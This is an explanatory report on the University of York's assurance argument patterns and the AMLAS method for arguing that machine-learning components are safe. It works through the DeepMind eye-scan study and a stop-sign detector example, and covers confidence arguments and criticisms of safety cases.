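# Assurance argument patterns for machine learning by Colin Paterson and co-authors at York

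## Safety cases and the eye-scan study that led to the first pattern

Assurance argument patterns for machine learning are reusable templates for arguing that a component trained on data is safe enough to use where its mistakes could hurt people. Chiara Picardi, Colin Paterson, Richard Hawkins, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, developed them in varying combinations from 2019 onwards. Research on machine learning mostly reports how well a model performs, but a hospital or a car maker also needs reasons to believe that the model will perform as well in use and that the performance requirements are the right ones. The work led to AMLAS, a six-stage method for developers that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

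### What a safety case is and how engineers draw one

Assurance means justified confidence that a system has some stated property, in this case safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The evidence almost always makes the conclusion probable rather than certain, so an assessor has to judge how probable it is. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, nuclear, aviation, medical and defence industries now use safety cases.

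Safety cases do not always work. After a Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed its safety case and judged it "virtually worthless as a safety tool", a paperwork exercise that missed the key dangers. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of the approach, argues that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports that conclusion. Templates carry the same risk, because filling in a form is easier than looking for hazards.

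Engineers can write the argument as prose, but readers struggle to see which sentence supports which. The most common alternative is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which York researchers began developing in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives its rules. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the claims below it support the claim above. A circle points to an item of evidence, such as a test report, and context boxes at the side specify what the words in a claim refer to.

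Hawkins uses an insulin pump as a small example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. One context box identifies the pump by its design document, and another defines routine use by the user's guide. A third defines "adequately safe" to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The strategy is to go through the hazard log one entry at a time, so the next row has separate claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each needs further claims beneath it until they are concrete enough for evidence to support directly.

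If the hazard log omits a hazard, every claim below the strategy in that diagram can be true and the pump can still injure someone. In 2011, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, proposed separating the argument about the hazards from the argument about whether to trust the log. A small black rectangle, called an assurance claim point (ACP), marks a link that needs a separate confidence argument. An ACP can sit on the link from a claim to its sub-claims (are these enough?), to a context (is this the right hazard list, and did its compilers do the job properly?) or to evidence (is this test relevant to the claim, and did the testers follow the procedure?). The confidence argument gives the grounds for trusting the item, identifies the remaining doubts, and explains why they are too small to cause concern.

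An argument pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks. The pump's argument becomes a pattern if its top claim is changed to "{system} is adequately safe for {use}" and the row below has one claim for each hazard in that system's log. Engineers instantiate the pattern by filling the blanks with a real system's claims, documents and evidence. Under the standard, a pattern's author should also write down when the pattern applies and what work remains after using it. According to the standard, drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. This also applies to an argument made by filling in a pattern.

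### Training, testing and overfitting

The models in the York papers are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input with the right answer, or label. A neural network is in effect a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. During training, a program runs the examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Developers choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the network, by comparing candidate models on a second set of examples, the validation data. They then measure the finished model's performance on a third set, the test data, which should not have influenced any earlier decision.

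The third set is needed because a model can overfit, which means that it scores well on its training examples by learning accidental features of them and then does worse on new cases. Suppose most scans of some disease came from one clinic, whose scanner leaves a faint pattern of noise. The model may learn to identify the disease by the noise. Test scans from other clinics would expose this, but new scans from the same clinic would not, because the noise would still lead the model to the right answer. A good test score is therefore evidence only about cases like those in the test set, and somebody still has to argue that the model will be used on similar cases.

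### The retinal study and its unstated argument

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for reading eye scans, developed by a team from DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London. The scans are made by optical coherence tomography, which uses near-infrared light to image the retina in three dimensions. For each scan, the system recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only.

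It uses two networks. The segmentation network turns the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes of tissue, disease feature or image fault. The team trained it on 877 scans. Ophthalmologists had outlined the tissues by hand on about three of the 128 slices in each scan. The classification network uses the map to recommend a referral. The team trained it on 14,884 tissue maps that the segmentation network had produced from the scans of 7,621 patients. The team trained five copies of each network and averaged the results.

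The system made wrong recommendations for 55 of 997 further patients, an error rate of 5.5 percent. The two best of eight human experts, working from the scans alone, had error rates of 6.7 and 6.8 percent. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent referral.

De Fauw and colleagues were writing medical research, so they had no reason to draw up a safety case. Picardi and Habli (2019) drew an assurance case (safety cases are one type) for the study in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, using only the study's own reasoning and data. The diagram for the classification network is short, with the test results almost directly beneath the main claim that the network matches or exceeds expert performance.

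Drawing the links opens them to challenge. In the fragment about the first network, Picardi and Habli claimed that the tissue maps do not depend on the type of scanner, and supported this with scores of 99.21 and 99.93 percent on two scanner types. Those scores measure how well the whole system separates urgent referrals from the rest, so they are only indirect evidence about the maps.

### Six questions for an assessor

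Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli took the reconstruction further in a paper at the computer safety conference SAFECOMP 2019. They asked what else an assessor would need to know before accepting that the test results supported the performance claim, and grouped the answers under six considerations: the clinical setting, the benchmark, the choice of model, the training data, the test data and the development process. Details in the study by De Fauw and colleagues show how much each can matter.

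It is unclear whether the result would hold outside Moorfields Eye Hospital. The scans came from 32 Moorfields sites in and around London, which gave a varied population, but all the patients came through one hospital's referral pathway. Picardi and Habli limited their claims to that setting and saw no evidence for going beyond it. Such evidence is slow to gather. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues reported the HERMES study in *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* in 2025, seven years after the original paper. It included an accuracy study of a Moorfields–DeepMind model on referrals from community optometrists.

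The benchmark needs the same scrutiny, because "as good as experts" depends on which experts were tested and what they could see. All eight worked at Moorfields; four were retina specialists and four were optometrists, with between 2.5 and 21 years of experience. From the scan alone, six did significantly worse than the system. When they also had a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes, only three did. Even then, the eight agreed with one another on just 63.5 percent of cases. The team scored everyone against a gold standard that graders had worked out afterwards from the patients' records, which is a better reference than a vote among experts. Even with that standard, it remains unclear whether matching a good specialist is enough for a machine that may assess far more patients than any specialist does.

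De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral, and it had the same 5.5 percent error rate as the two-network system. The case for two networks therefore has to rest on their other advantages. A clinician can inspect the tissue map, and developers can adapt the first network to a new scanner without retraining the second. Picardi and Habli pointed out that the first advantage is limited, because the clinician can see the map but not how the second network gets from the map to a decision. They also marked the claim that clinicians can make use of the map as still needing support.

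When the team tested the system on scans from a second manufacturer's machine, which the training data did not include, the error rate rose to 46.6 percent. After they added 152 hand-outlined scans from that machine and retrained the first network, it fell to 3.4 percent, or 4 errors in 116 patients. The design can therefore be adapted with few new scans, but somebody has to know that it needs adapting. An assessor would want a list of the scanners in use wherever the system will be used. The labels for the classification network came from an automated search of clinical notes, with ophthalmologists and optometrists reviewing the scans. An assessor would also ask how many of these labels are wrong and whether the errors cluster in one disease.

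The size of the test set matters most for rare, serious errors. The set included 252 patients who needed urgent referral, and the system sent none of them to observation only. That is reassuring, but zero in 252 is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true rate of up to about 1.2 percent, or one urgent patient in 85. The team had also removed scans with severe image faults before dividing up the data, which was reasonable because a clinic would retake them. The test results therefore don't show what the system does if a clinic forgets to retake one. The test data for the first network have a subtler problem. The paper illustrates that network's maps with examples from a "segmentation test set" of 224 scans, which appear to be the same 224 the developers used to choose the network's settings. The test on 997 patients avoids this problem, but it tests the two networks together.

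The development process is the hardest of the six to judge from a published paper. De Fauw and colleagues omitted dropout and weight decay, two standard guards against overfitting, from the segmentation network because preliminary experiments had shown no improvement. That may well have been right, but an assessor would ask what the experiments were, how many other designs the team tried and discarded, and whether anyone could rebuild the model from the records. The team described its methods in detail but could not release the code, which relied on proprietary components.

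The York authors presented all six as requirements for deployment, not as faults in the study. De Fauw and colleagues took a similar view of their own result and named a randomised controlled trial as a next step.

### The 2019 pattern

Picardi and Habli had noticed that their two diagrams had the same structure. Each had a performance claim in the middle, with evidence under it and boxes around it for the technology, the setting, the benchmark, and the training, validation and test data. The SAFECOMP paper developed this structure into a pattern for medical diagnosis systems and attached five ACPs to it. A developer using the pattern must describe the data, setting and benchmark in the boxes, and justify trusting them at the ACPs.

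In the pattern for the eye scans, "14,884 scans from 7,621 patients" fills the training-data blank, and a reader of the bare diagram might accept that without question. In a confidence argument about the same data, the developer would have to give the grounds for trusting them (clinicians reviewed the labels), state the doubts (an unknown number of wrong labels, and scanners that the data do not cover) and explain why the doubts are tolerable. A developer who cannot explain that can either collect more data or narrow the setting, for instance to clinics that use the original scanner, so that the claim no longer goes beyond the evidence. Facts about the development process also belong in confidence arguments, under the rule of Hawkins and colleagues that the main argument should contain only claims about the system itself.

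Some of the assessor's questions cannot be answered by examining the model alone. Picardi and Habli said that their assurance case did not directly address patient safety, and they left open how to treat human and organisational factors. The pattern has the same limits because its central claim is about performance. If the system recommends observation for a patient whose retina is bleeding, the harm depends on whether an optometrist also looks at the scan, how soon the patient comes back, and whether the clinic would notice if such errors became more common. The safety case for the whole referral service has to cover those matters and decide what error rate the service can tolerate. Until that decision is made, there is no basis for judging whether an error rate of 5.5 percent is safe. The York group's next version, which Picardi, Paterson and colleagues published in 2020 in *Assurance Argument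 Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, therefore starts from what the wider system needs from the model.

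## The 2020 pattern: one safety claim and the arguments for trusting it

The top claim of the 2020 pattern is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in the defined operating context. An ML safety requirement is a measurable requirement on the model, derived from what the whole system needs to be safe. For a car, engineers analyse the vehicle's hazards, write safety requirements to control them, and allocate some of those requirements to the model.

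Two equally accurate models can differ in whether they meet such requirements. Suppose two eye-scan models each make 55 wrong recommendations in 997. The first sends 55 healthy patients to appointments they don't need, and the second sends home 55 patients who need urgent treatment. A clinic with a separate limit on missed urgent referrals would reject the second.

Picardi and colleagues replaced the 2019 pattern's benchmark with the safety requirements, so the people who analyse the system's hazards now have to decide whether matching a specialist is good enough. If they set the wrong requirement, a model can satisfy it and still hurt someone. Picardi and colleagues called generating these requirements an open challenge.

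The verification results sit directly under the top claim as its evidence, and five context boxes identify the items the claim depends on. Each of these six links has an assurance claim point, and the one for the verification evidence is new.

| ACP | Item | What the developer has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ML safety requirements | They keep the intent of the system's safety requirements, cover all of them and are unambiguous |
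| 2 | Operating environment | The description fits the conditions in which the system will work |
| 3 | Model | It has the properties it needs, and the way the team built it explains why |
| 4 | Development data | They are good enough to train and tune the model |
| 5 | Test data | They are good enough to measure how it handles new cases |
| 6 | Verification results | The tests were independent and sufficient to support the top claim |

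Picardi and colleagues supplied one general pattern for all these confidence arguments. The developer names the item, the properties it should have (its desiderata), and the activities intended to produce them. The developer uses these to fill in the top claim, which is that the activities ensure the desiderata for that item. Below it the developer puts one claim for each desideratum, then claims about the activities intended to produce it, and finally the evidence.

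The 2020 paper fills in the pattern for ACP3 as an example. The model has to be performant, robust and interpretable. Under "performant", the claims are that the performance metrics suit the requirement, that training and the choice of settings gave the model the required performance, and that the model meets the metrics. A performance report supports the last claim. The branches for robustness and interpretability contain claims but no evidence.

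### From the model to the system, and the process behind it

The claim about the model is one of four supporting the system-level claim that the component's contribution to the system's safety is acceptably managed. The other three concern integration, monitoring and updates. Engineers have to connect the model to its sensors and protect the rest of the system from the model's mistakes, for instance with a checker that blocks invalid outputs. In operation, somebody has to monitor the model's inputs, outputs and internal workings, and the environment, in case the original assumptions stop holding. Updates can introduce new errors, so they need evidence too. The authors did not expect safety-critical systems to use models that keep learning in service. They gave no patterns for these three claims and left deployment largely to future work, which AMLAS addressed a year later.

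Picardi and colleagues added a process to the pattern to set out the work developers need to do. They based it on discussions with experts in organisations that build machine-learning components for safety-related tasks. Its five stages are requirements elicitation, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The process diagram has four parallel lanes. The middle two show development activities and assurance activities, and the outer two show what these produce, such as data sets, models and reports. Each of the first four stages ends with a completed confidence argument, so developers build the safety case alongside the model. They may repeat the stages several times before they have an acceptable model.

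The two middle lanes are separate because Paterson and co-authors preferred the people who check the work to be independent of the people who do it. The assurance team gathers its own verification data, seeks out rare and difficult cases, and withholds the data from the developers until the model is final. It also independently turns the written requirements into a testable form, which can expose an ambiguity that the developers resolved without noticing.

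Developers often adjust a model by hand until it works, and the authors considered this unacceptable for safety-related systems. They introduced a development log, in which the team records each change to the training process, the problem in the last performance report that prompted it, and why the team chose that remedy. For example, an entry might explain that the team added dropout because the model was overfitting. For the eye-scan study, such a log would show an assessor the experiments that led the team to leave out dropout.

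### Whether an activity shows that a property was achieved

"Ensure" is the weakest word in the confidence pattern. Suppose developers add artificially blurred scans to the training data to make the model robust to blur. They can easily prove that they added the scans, but only tests on blurred scans can show whether the model now performs well on them. The ACP3 example includes the claims that the training process ensures robustness and that augmenting the data has improved it. An assessor should want test results from before and after the augmentation to support the second claim, and should be wary of the first without them.

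Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby build this distinction into a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and requires a stated justification for moving from one to the other. In its Second World War example, American aircraft returned from combat with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the engines needed more armour, although the counts seemed to favour the fuselage. The counts covered only the planes that came back, and he reasoned that those hit heavily in the engines had not survived.

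They also recommend measuring how well evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite. One measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

where C is the useful claim and E is the evidence. To apply it to the blurred scans, take some invented figures. Careful teams add such scans routinely, so the probability that they did so might be 0.9 if the model is robust and 0.8 if it is not. With logarithms to base 10, the measure is 0.05. A demanding test that a robust model passes with probability 0.9 and a fragile one with probability 0.1 has a measure of 0.95. A developer who fills the pattern with activities alone has therefore hardly supported the claim.

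Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that an assurance case can only set out reasons for safety that are already part of a system's design. For a component that already exists, assessors must either discover such reasons or place the component in an architecture where little depends on it. Discovering them may be infeasible for machine learning components, which lack the structure that would supply them. The York process helps by starting before the model exists, but most of the reasons it produces concern how the team trained and tested the model rather than how the model works. The integration claim is therefore more important than its brief treatment in the 2020 paper suggests.

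### Where the demand for confidence stops

Picardi and colleagues wrote that developers must identify a sufficient set of desiderata, but gave no test for whether a set is sufficient. They took their lists from a 2019 paper by Rob Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, leaving out reusability, one of its four properties for models, because they considered it less relevant to safety. That was reasonable, but developers who use the pattern will have to make similar judgments and persuade a reviewer to accept them.

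Assurance 2.0 would require the developer to write the judgment down as a side-claim, such as "a model with these three properties is trustworthy enough for this use." The side-claim and the claims about each property must together imply the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if they only suggest it, the gap may hide a safety flaw. When engineers divide an argument by hazard, they can support the side-claim by showing that a competent team used an accepted method of hazard analysis. Picardi and colleagues cite no comparable method for desiderata.

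The confidence pattern also contains two ACPs, numbered 7 and 8, which the paper's text does not explain. They appear to mark context boxes, and under the usual rule each would need another confidence argument. If that argument followed the same pattern, it would contain two more ACPs, each needing its own argument, and the chain would never end.

The 2011 paper by Hawkins and colleagues says developers should stop dividing a confidence claim when no reasonable observer would deny that the cited item is positive evidence for it. They can accept a remaining doubt if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or would barely weaken the safety argument, and the effort they put into a doubt should reflect its risk. In the insulin-pump example, a word processor might have corrupted the design document. The developers can tolerate that doubt because nobody has reported such faults in the program and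 because tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document. For a large system, the paper allows developers to write confidence arguments only for the parts of the safety argument that reduce risk most.

Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter rule, under which developers stop work when they have considered every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision to deploy. Developers may leave doubts unresolved if they record them and judge the risk acceptable. Both rules depend on human judgment, but a reviewer can disagree with a recorded doubt more easily than with a general assurance that the work is adequate.

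If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the six items in the York pattern, multiplying these figures gives 74 percent confidence in all six together. Adding up the doubts instead, which allows for connected failures, gives 70 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, dropped them for general use because the results fall at every level of an argument, largely regardless of its structure. Their new method takes account of why a claim has several supports. For example, diverse evidence for the same point can raise confidence. They apply the method only after checking the logic and looking for objections.

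The supports in the York pattern differ in a similar way. Good results on independent verification data can make up for some doubt about the training data, because the tests measure the model itself. But they cannot make up for wrong requirements or a wrong description of the environment, because testers use both to decide what to test. ACP1 and ACP2 therefore deserve the most scrutiny. Several supports can also share a weakness. If the training, test and verification scans all come from one hospital, a developer could write a separate confidence argument for each dataset and still miss the shared source. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues assigned the check for shared weaknesses to an overall confidence argument, but the 2020 paper has no pattern for one.

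Other ways of expressing confidence have problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating it and got implausible results from all of them by altering the original authors' examples. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler score, the share of raised doubts that have been resolved, which does not reflect how much each doubt matters. Few practitioners seem to use the formal methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. The paper uses Assurance 2.0 anyway, in the expectation that it will help in comparing cases even if it cannot yield a reliable probability for the top claim.

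### Separate arguments and the critics of safety cases

Hawkins and colleagues separated safety arguments from confidence arguments because documents that combined them had become unmanageable. Writers included anything that might affect safety, "just in case", and reviewers lost sight of the risks and gaps. They reported that separating the two made the arguments clearer and the core argument shorter, but they based this on their own preliminary experience, not a controlled comparison.

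The 2020 diagram separates the main argument from the confidence arguments, which leaves the main argument with only one claim and one item of evidence. Almost all the reasoning is in the confidence arguments, where a hurried reader may not look. Bloomfield and Rushby keep side-claims attached to the steps they support, because side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt. Their layout seems safer for a machine learning model, where side-claims make up most of the case.

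Leveson (2011) makes a broader criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Besides confirmation bias, her objections include safety cases that developers write after the design is finished and cases that exist only as paperwork. She also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, a former North Sea safety regulator, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source for this and that published data did not support it. However, the North Sea figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory there, so they cannot be used to compare accident rates before and after the requirement. He agreed that rigorous studies are scarce, but pointed to a 2003 review that found good support for the view that safety cases improve hazard identification.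 Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that proponents have relied on theory and on "plausible, common-sense arguments".

Few of Leveson's opponents dispute the risk of confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that research had shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of it. Wilkinson proposes a well-paid, high-status regulator who challenges the case rigorously. Leveson doubts that this is enough. As Andrew Rae summarised her view in the 2014 mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a safety case can draw the regulator into the mindset of the people who wrote it. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, fairly asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias, though he offered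 no evidence that they don't.

The assurance team in the York process provides a real defence by looking for cases where the model fails. The 2020 confidence pattern is weaker on this point than its 2011 predecessor, which required developers to account for remaining doubts. The newer pattern has blanks for desiderata, activities and supporting evidence, but none for doubts. The ACP3 example includes a claim that the team has identified real-world situations to which the model is not robust, but the general template does not require such a claim, so a developer could fill in every blank without recording any reason for concern.

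In 2025, Hawkins accepted all three of Leveson's criticisms and proposed a remedy. Each time developers add a level to the argument, they must list serious challenges to it before going further. They can then rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, write a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange monitoring. They record the challenges, and independent reviewers examine the result. In his pump example, experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients react to the materials, so the developers add allergic reaction to the three hazards in their log. The 2011 version of the example also listed electric shock, which is still missing from the 2025 log after the challenges.

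## What supports the claims about data, model and verification

A completed confidence argument is only as good as the properties a developer chooses and the evidence for them. The York patterns take their lists of properties from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for producing safety evidence. The 2020 paper illustrates the properties with short, unconnected examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows one component, a detector that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's video, through all the stages of AMLAS. Its figures are illustrative, not measurements from a real detector.

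### Requirements for a stop-sign detector

A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at speed. The engineers therefore begin with the number of missed signs they can accept per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance. Together these give the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The detector gets many frames of each sign, and the car's decision software combines the results, so the detector can fail in some frames without harm. The car's top speed and its braking distance on a bad road determine how early it must recognise the sign. From these factors Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements, though they do not give the intermediate figures:

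- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95 percent of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none is below 1 percent in each frame, because a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision.
- SR3: the detector places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that the car does not obey a sign meant for another road.

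The 95 percent in SR1 could apply to all frames pooled together or to each sign separately. The second reading is much safer, because under the first a detector could meet the requirement while finding 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. At 30 miles per hour and 30 frames a second, a car takes about 180 pictures of a sign over the last 80 metres. If each frame had an independent 5 percent chance of failure, a run of ten misses would almost never happen. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a branch that hides the sign in one will usually hide it in the next. SR2 has a similar weakness, since a red advertising board could cause a false detection in every frame as the car approaches it.

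The developers next translate these requirements into a measure they can use in training. MLR1 requires the detector's mean average precision for stop signs to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence needed to report a sign raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A report counts as correct if the detector's box overlaps the true box sufficiently.

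Paterson and colleagues treat this measure as a weighted combination of SR1 to SR3 and expect developers to justify the threshold. A score of 0.90 does not guarantee any of the three. A detector that finds 90 percent of signs without a false alarm, and never finds the rest, scores 0.90 and fails SR1. If every test image contains a stop sign, the score does not measure false alarms on roads without one, which SR2 covers. For SR3, suppose a sign 80 metres away measures nine pixels by nine and the detector draws a box of ten pixels by ten around it. The two overlap by 81 percent, but software that judged distance from the width of the box would place the sign 8 metres too close.

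The check that Paterson and co-authors propose for SR3 also establishes the wrong implication. It would show that a box overlap bad enough to violate MLR1 also violates SR3, but the safety argument requires that any detector meeting MLR1 also meets SR3. A safer approach is to test SR1, SR2 and SR3 directly and use average precision only to compare models during development.

MLR2 requires the same performance in difficult conditions. There are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, not counting other types of sign. The wording doesn't specify whether the detector must score 0.90 in every combination or only on average. If only the average counts, the detector could meet the requirement even if it failed completely in one combination.

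### Data

Ashmore and colleagues list four properties for data. Relevant data match the setting in which the system will work. Complete data cover the range of that setting, including suitable combinations of features. Balanced data contain suitable proportions of each class and feature. Accurate data have correct measurements and labels. For example, a data set with equal numbers of cats and dogs is balanced by class, but it is incomplete if every dog is on grass.

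The 2020 paper illustrates completeness with a model that identifies conditions from scans made in UK hospitals. The data must come from all four types of MRI machine in use there, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four. A single scan from the fourth machine would satisfy that wording. Even with thousands of scans from that machine, the model could overfit to the machine if nearly all of them showed the same disease, so an assessor would want a table showing how many scans of each disease came from each machine.

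Under AMLAS, developers write down specific data requirements and support two claims about them. The first is that data meeting the requirements would make it possible to train a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues claim only that such a model is possible, because data alone cannot guarantee one. Developers support this claim with a justification report, typically based on expert review and statistical analysis. The second claim is that the collected data meet the requirements, which developers support with validation results for each of the four properties.

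Their AMLAS guidance includes two cases that show why developers should write these requirements down. DeepMind trained a model to detect acute kidney failure using data from patients who were 93.6 percent male, although hospitals would also use it for women. In a retinal study, Krause and colleagues reduced a model's errors by 30 percent when they replaced labels from a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists agreed on through adjudication.

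Paterson and colleagues give five data requirements for the stop-sign detector, with examples of evidence. This report adds the questions in the last column, which an assessor might raise.

| Requirement | Evidence in the example | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are representative of those from the car's camera | Another camera took them, with comparable performance and identical resolution | Was it at the same height and angle? |
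| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team must remove signs that do not apply in the UK | Where will the missing UK signs come from? |
| DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something partly hides it | Trained staff drew the boxes, and the team checked a random sample | How many boxes in the sample were wrong? |
| DR4: each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of images | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the plentiful speed signs | Does the car need to tell the merged signs apart? |
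| DR5: images cover each viable combination of conditions | Images with heavy rain were too few, so the team added synthetic ones | Which combinations are still missing? |

Removing foreign signs may not be enough to meet DR2, so a British team would need to test on British images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes road-sign models that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained on German images. The researchers then tested the models on Belgian and Chinese signs, after removing sign types that had no German equivalent. The accuracy of their largest model still fell from 96.45 percent on German signs to 88.17 percent on Belgian ones and 81.50 percent on Chinese ones.

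Meeting DR5 takes the most data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses no more than 5 percent of signs in one combination of conditions, testers need 59 independent images with no misses. Across 1,728 combinations, that is 101,952 images of stop signs. Some combinations cannot occur, but ruling out half would still leave about 51,000 images. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations in a similar example with 43 types of sign. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover everything, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. Ashmore and colleagues found no justified threshold for how much coverage is enough.

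DR4 covers images of other road signs, but none of the five requirements covers images of other objects that the detector might mistake for a stop sign, such as trees and red advertising boards. The developers need many of these images to train and test the detector against SR2.

### Model

A performant model scores well on measures that reflect its use in the real system. A robust model keeps performing well when inputs differ from the training data, such as when a road has flooded or a sensor has failed. An interpretable model produces something that helps people analyse its outputs, such as the tissue map in the eye-scan system.

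Picardi and colleagues illustrate robustness with a scratched camera lens. The original requirement is that small scratches should not affect accuracy too much. The developers make this measurable by requiring an accuracy of at least 0.98 with a scratch of up to 1 mm on the lens. They add synthetic scratches to the training images, then test the model on pictures taken through lenses they scratched in a laboratory. The requirement is useful because a mechanic can measure a scratch and decide whether to replace the lens.

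If the model classified 149 independent laboratory pictures correctly, the developers could be 95 percent confident that its accuracy was at least 0.98. But a thousand pictures taken through the same scratched lens would test only one scratch, so the developers would need many lenses, with scratches of different shapes in different places.

AMLAS moves these properties to an earlier part of the argument. The ML safety requirements must cover performance and robustness, and developers add interpretability where the system's safety depends on it. The argument about learning then needs evidence that the chosen model meets the requirements on the internal test data, which the developers hold back from training. It also needs evidence that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. The development log supports all three of these claims, so a gap in the log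 can weaken them all.

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, because others have used it successfully in autonomous driving. The developers save time by starting from a network trained for an autonomous truck. Ashmore and colleagues warn that reusing a network can carry over its faults. For example, a truck's camera may sit well above a car's, so the developers should check whether the new detector has trouble with signs seen from lower down.

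The team trains many candidate models and finds several that meet the requirements. It plots their missed signs against their false detections and chooses from the Pareto-optimal models, meaning those that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The choice depends on how the car responds to each kind of error. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the best trade-off may differ between town and country.

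Choosing the best of many candidates also makes the chosen model's test score too optimistic. Suppose that 50 models each miss 5 percent of signs in the long run, and the team tests them on 1,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, the luckiest model will probably appear to miss only about 3.5 percent. The team can use the internal test data to choose a model, but it needs new data to measure how good that model is.

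### Hidden and difficult test data

Verification should be comprehensive, contextually relevant and comprehensible. Ashmore and colleagues call it comprehensive if it covers all the requirements and operating conditions, as well as the properties developers claimed for the data and model. Contextually relevant tests cover conditions that matter in use, such as weather. Comprehensible results make their limits clear and help engineers find the cause of a failure.

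AMLAS keeps the 2020 rule that the assurance team hides the verification data from the developers until the model is final. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who can see the images on which their model fails may find another model that happens to pass on those images but still fails on similar ones. Hiding the images forces developers to deal with the whole class of failure.

This protection weakens with repeated use. If a model fails and the assurance team reports that fog was the problem, the developers learn something about the hidden images. Teams using AMLAS are expected to improve models that fail, so a careful assurance team would collect some new images for each attempt.

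The assurance team also looks for difficult cases, because ordinary driving data contain few of them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using high beam in fog and rain on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. For the stop-sign detector, the team adds images that show the extremes of each condition, and images that combine conditions human drivers find hard, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. It creates synthetic images where it cannot get real ones.

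A score on such data does not estimate performance on the road. Suppose a detector misses signs in 10 percent of foggy frames and 2 percent of clear ones. If half the verification frames are foggy, it misses 6 percent and appears to fail SR1. If 3 percent of frames on the road are foggy, it misses 2.24 percent and passes, although it is still dangerous in fog. The team should report results for each condition and use a separate, representative sample to estimate the overall rate. In both cases it should count different signs and journeys rather than frames, because 180 frames of one sign provide little more evidence than a few.

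AMLAS is inconsistent about verification data. The data argument includes claims that all three data sets are complete and balanced, but Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be either. Developers can avoid the problem by writing separate requirements for the verification data.

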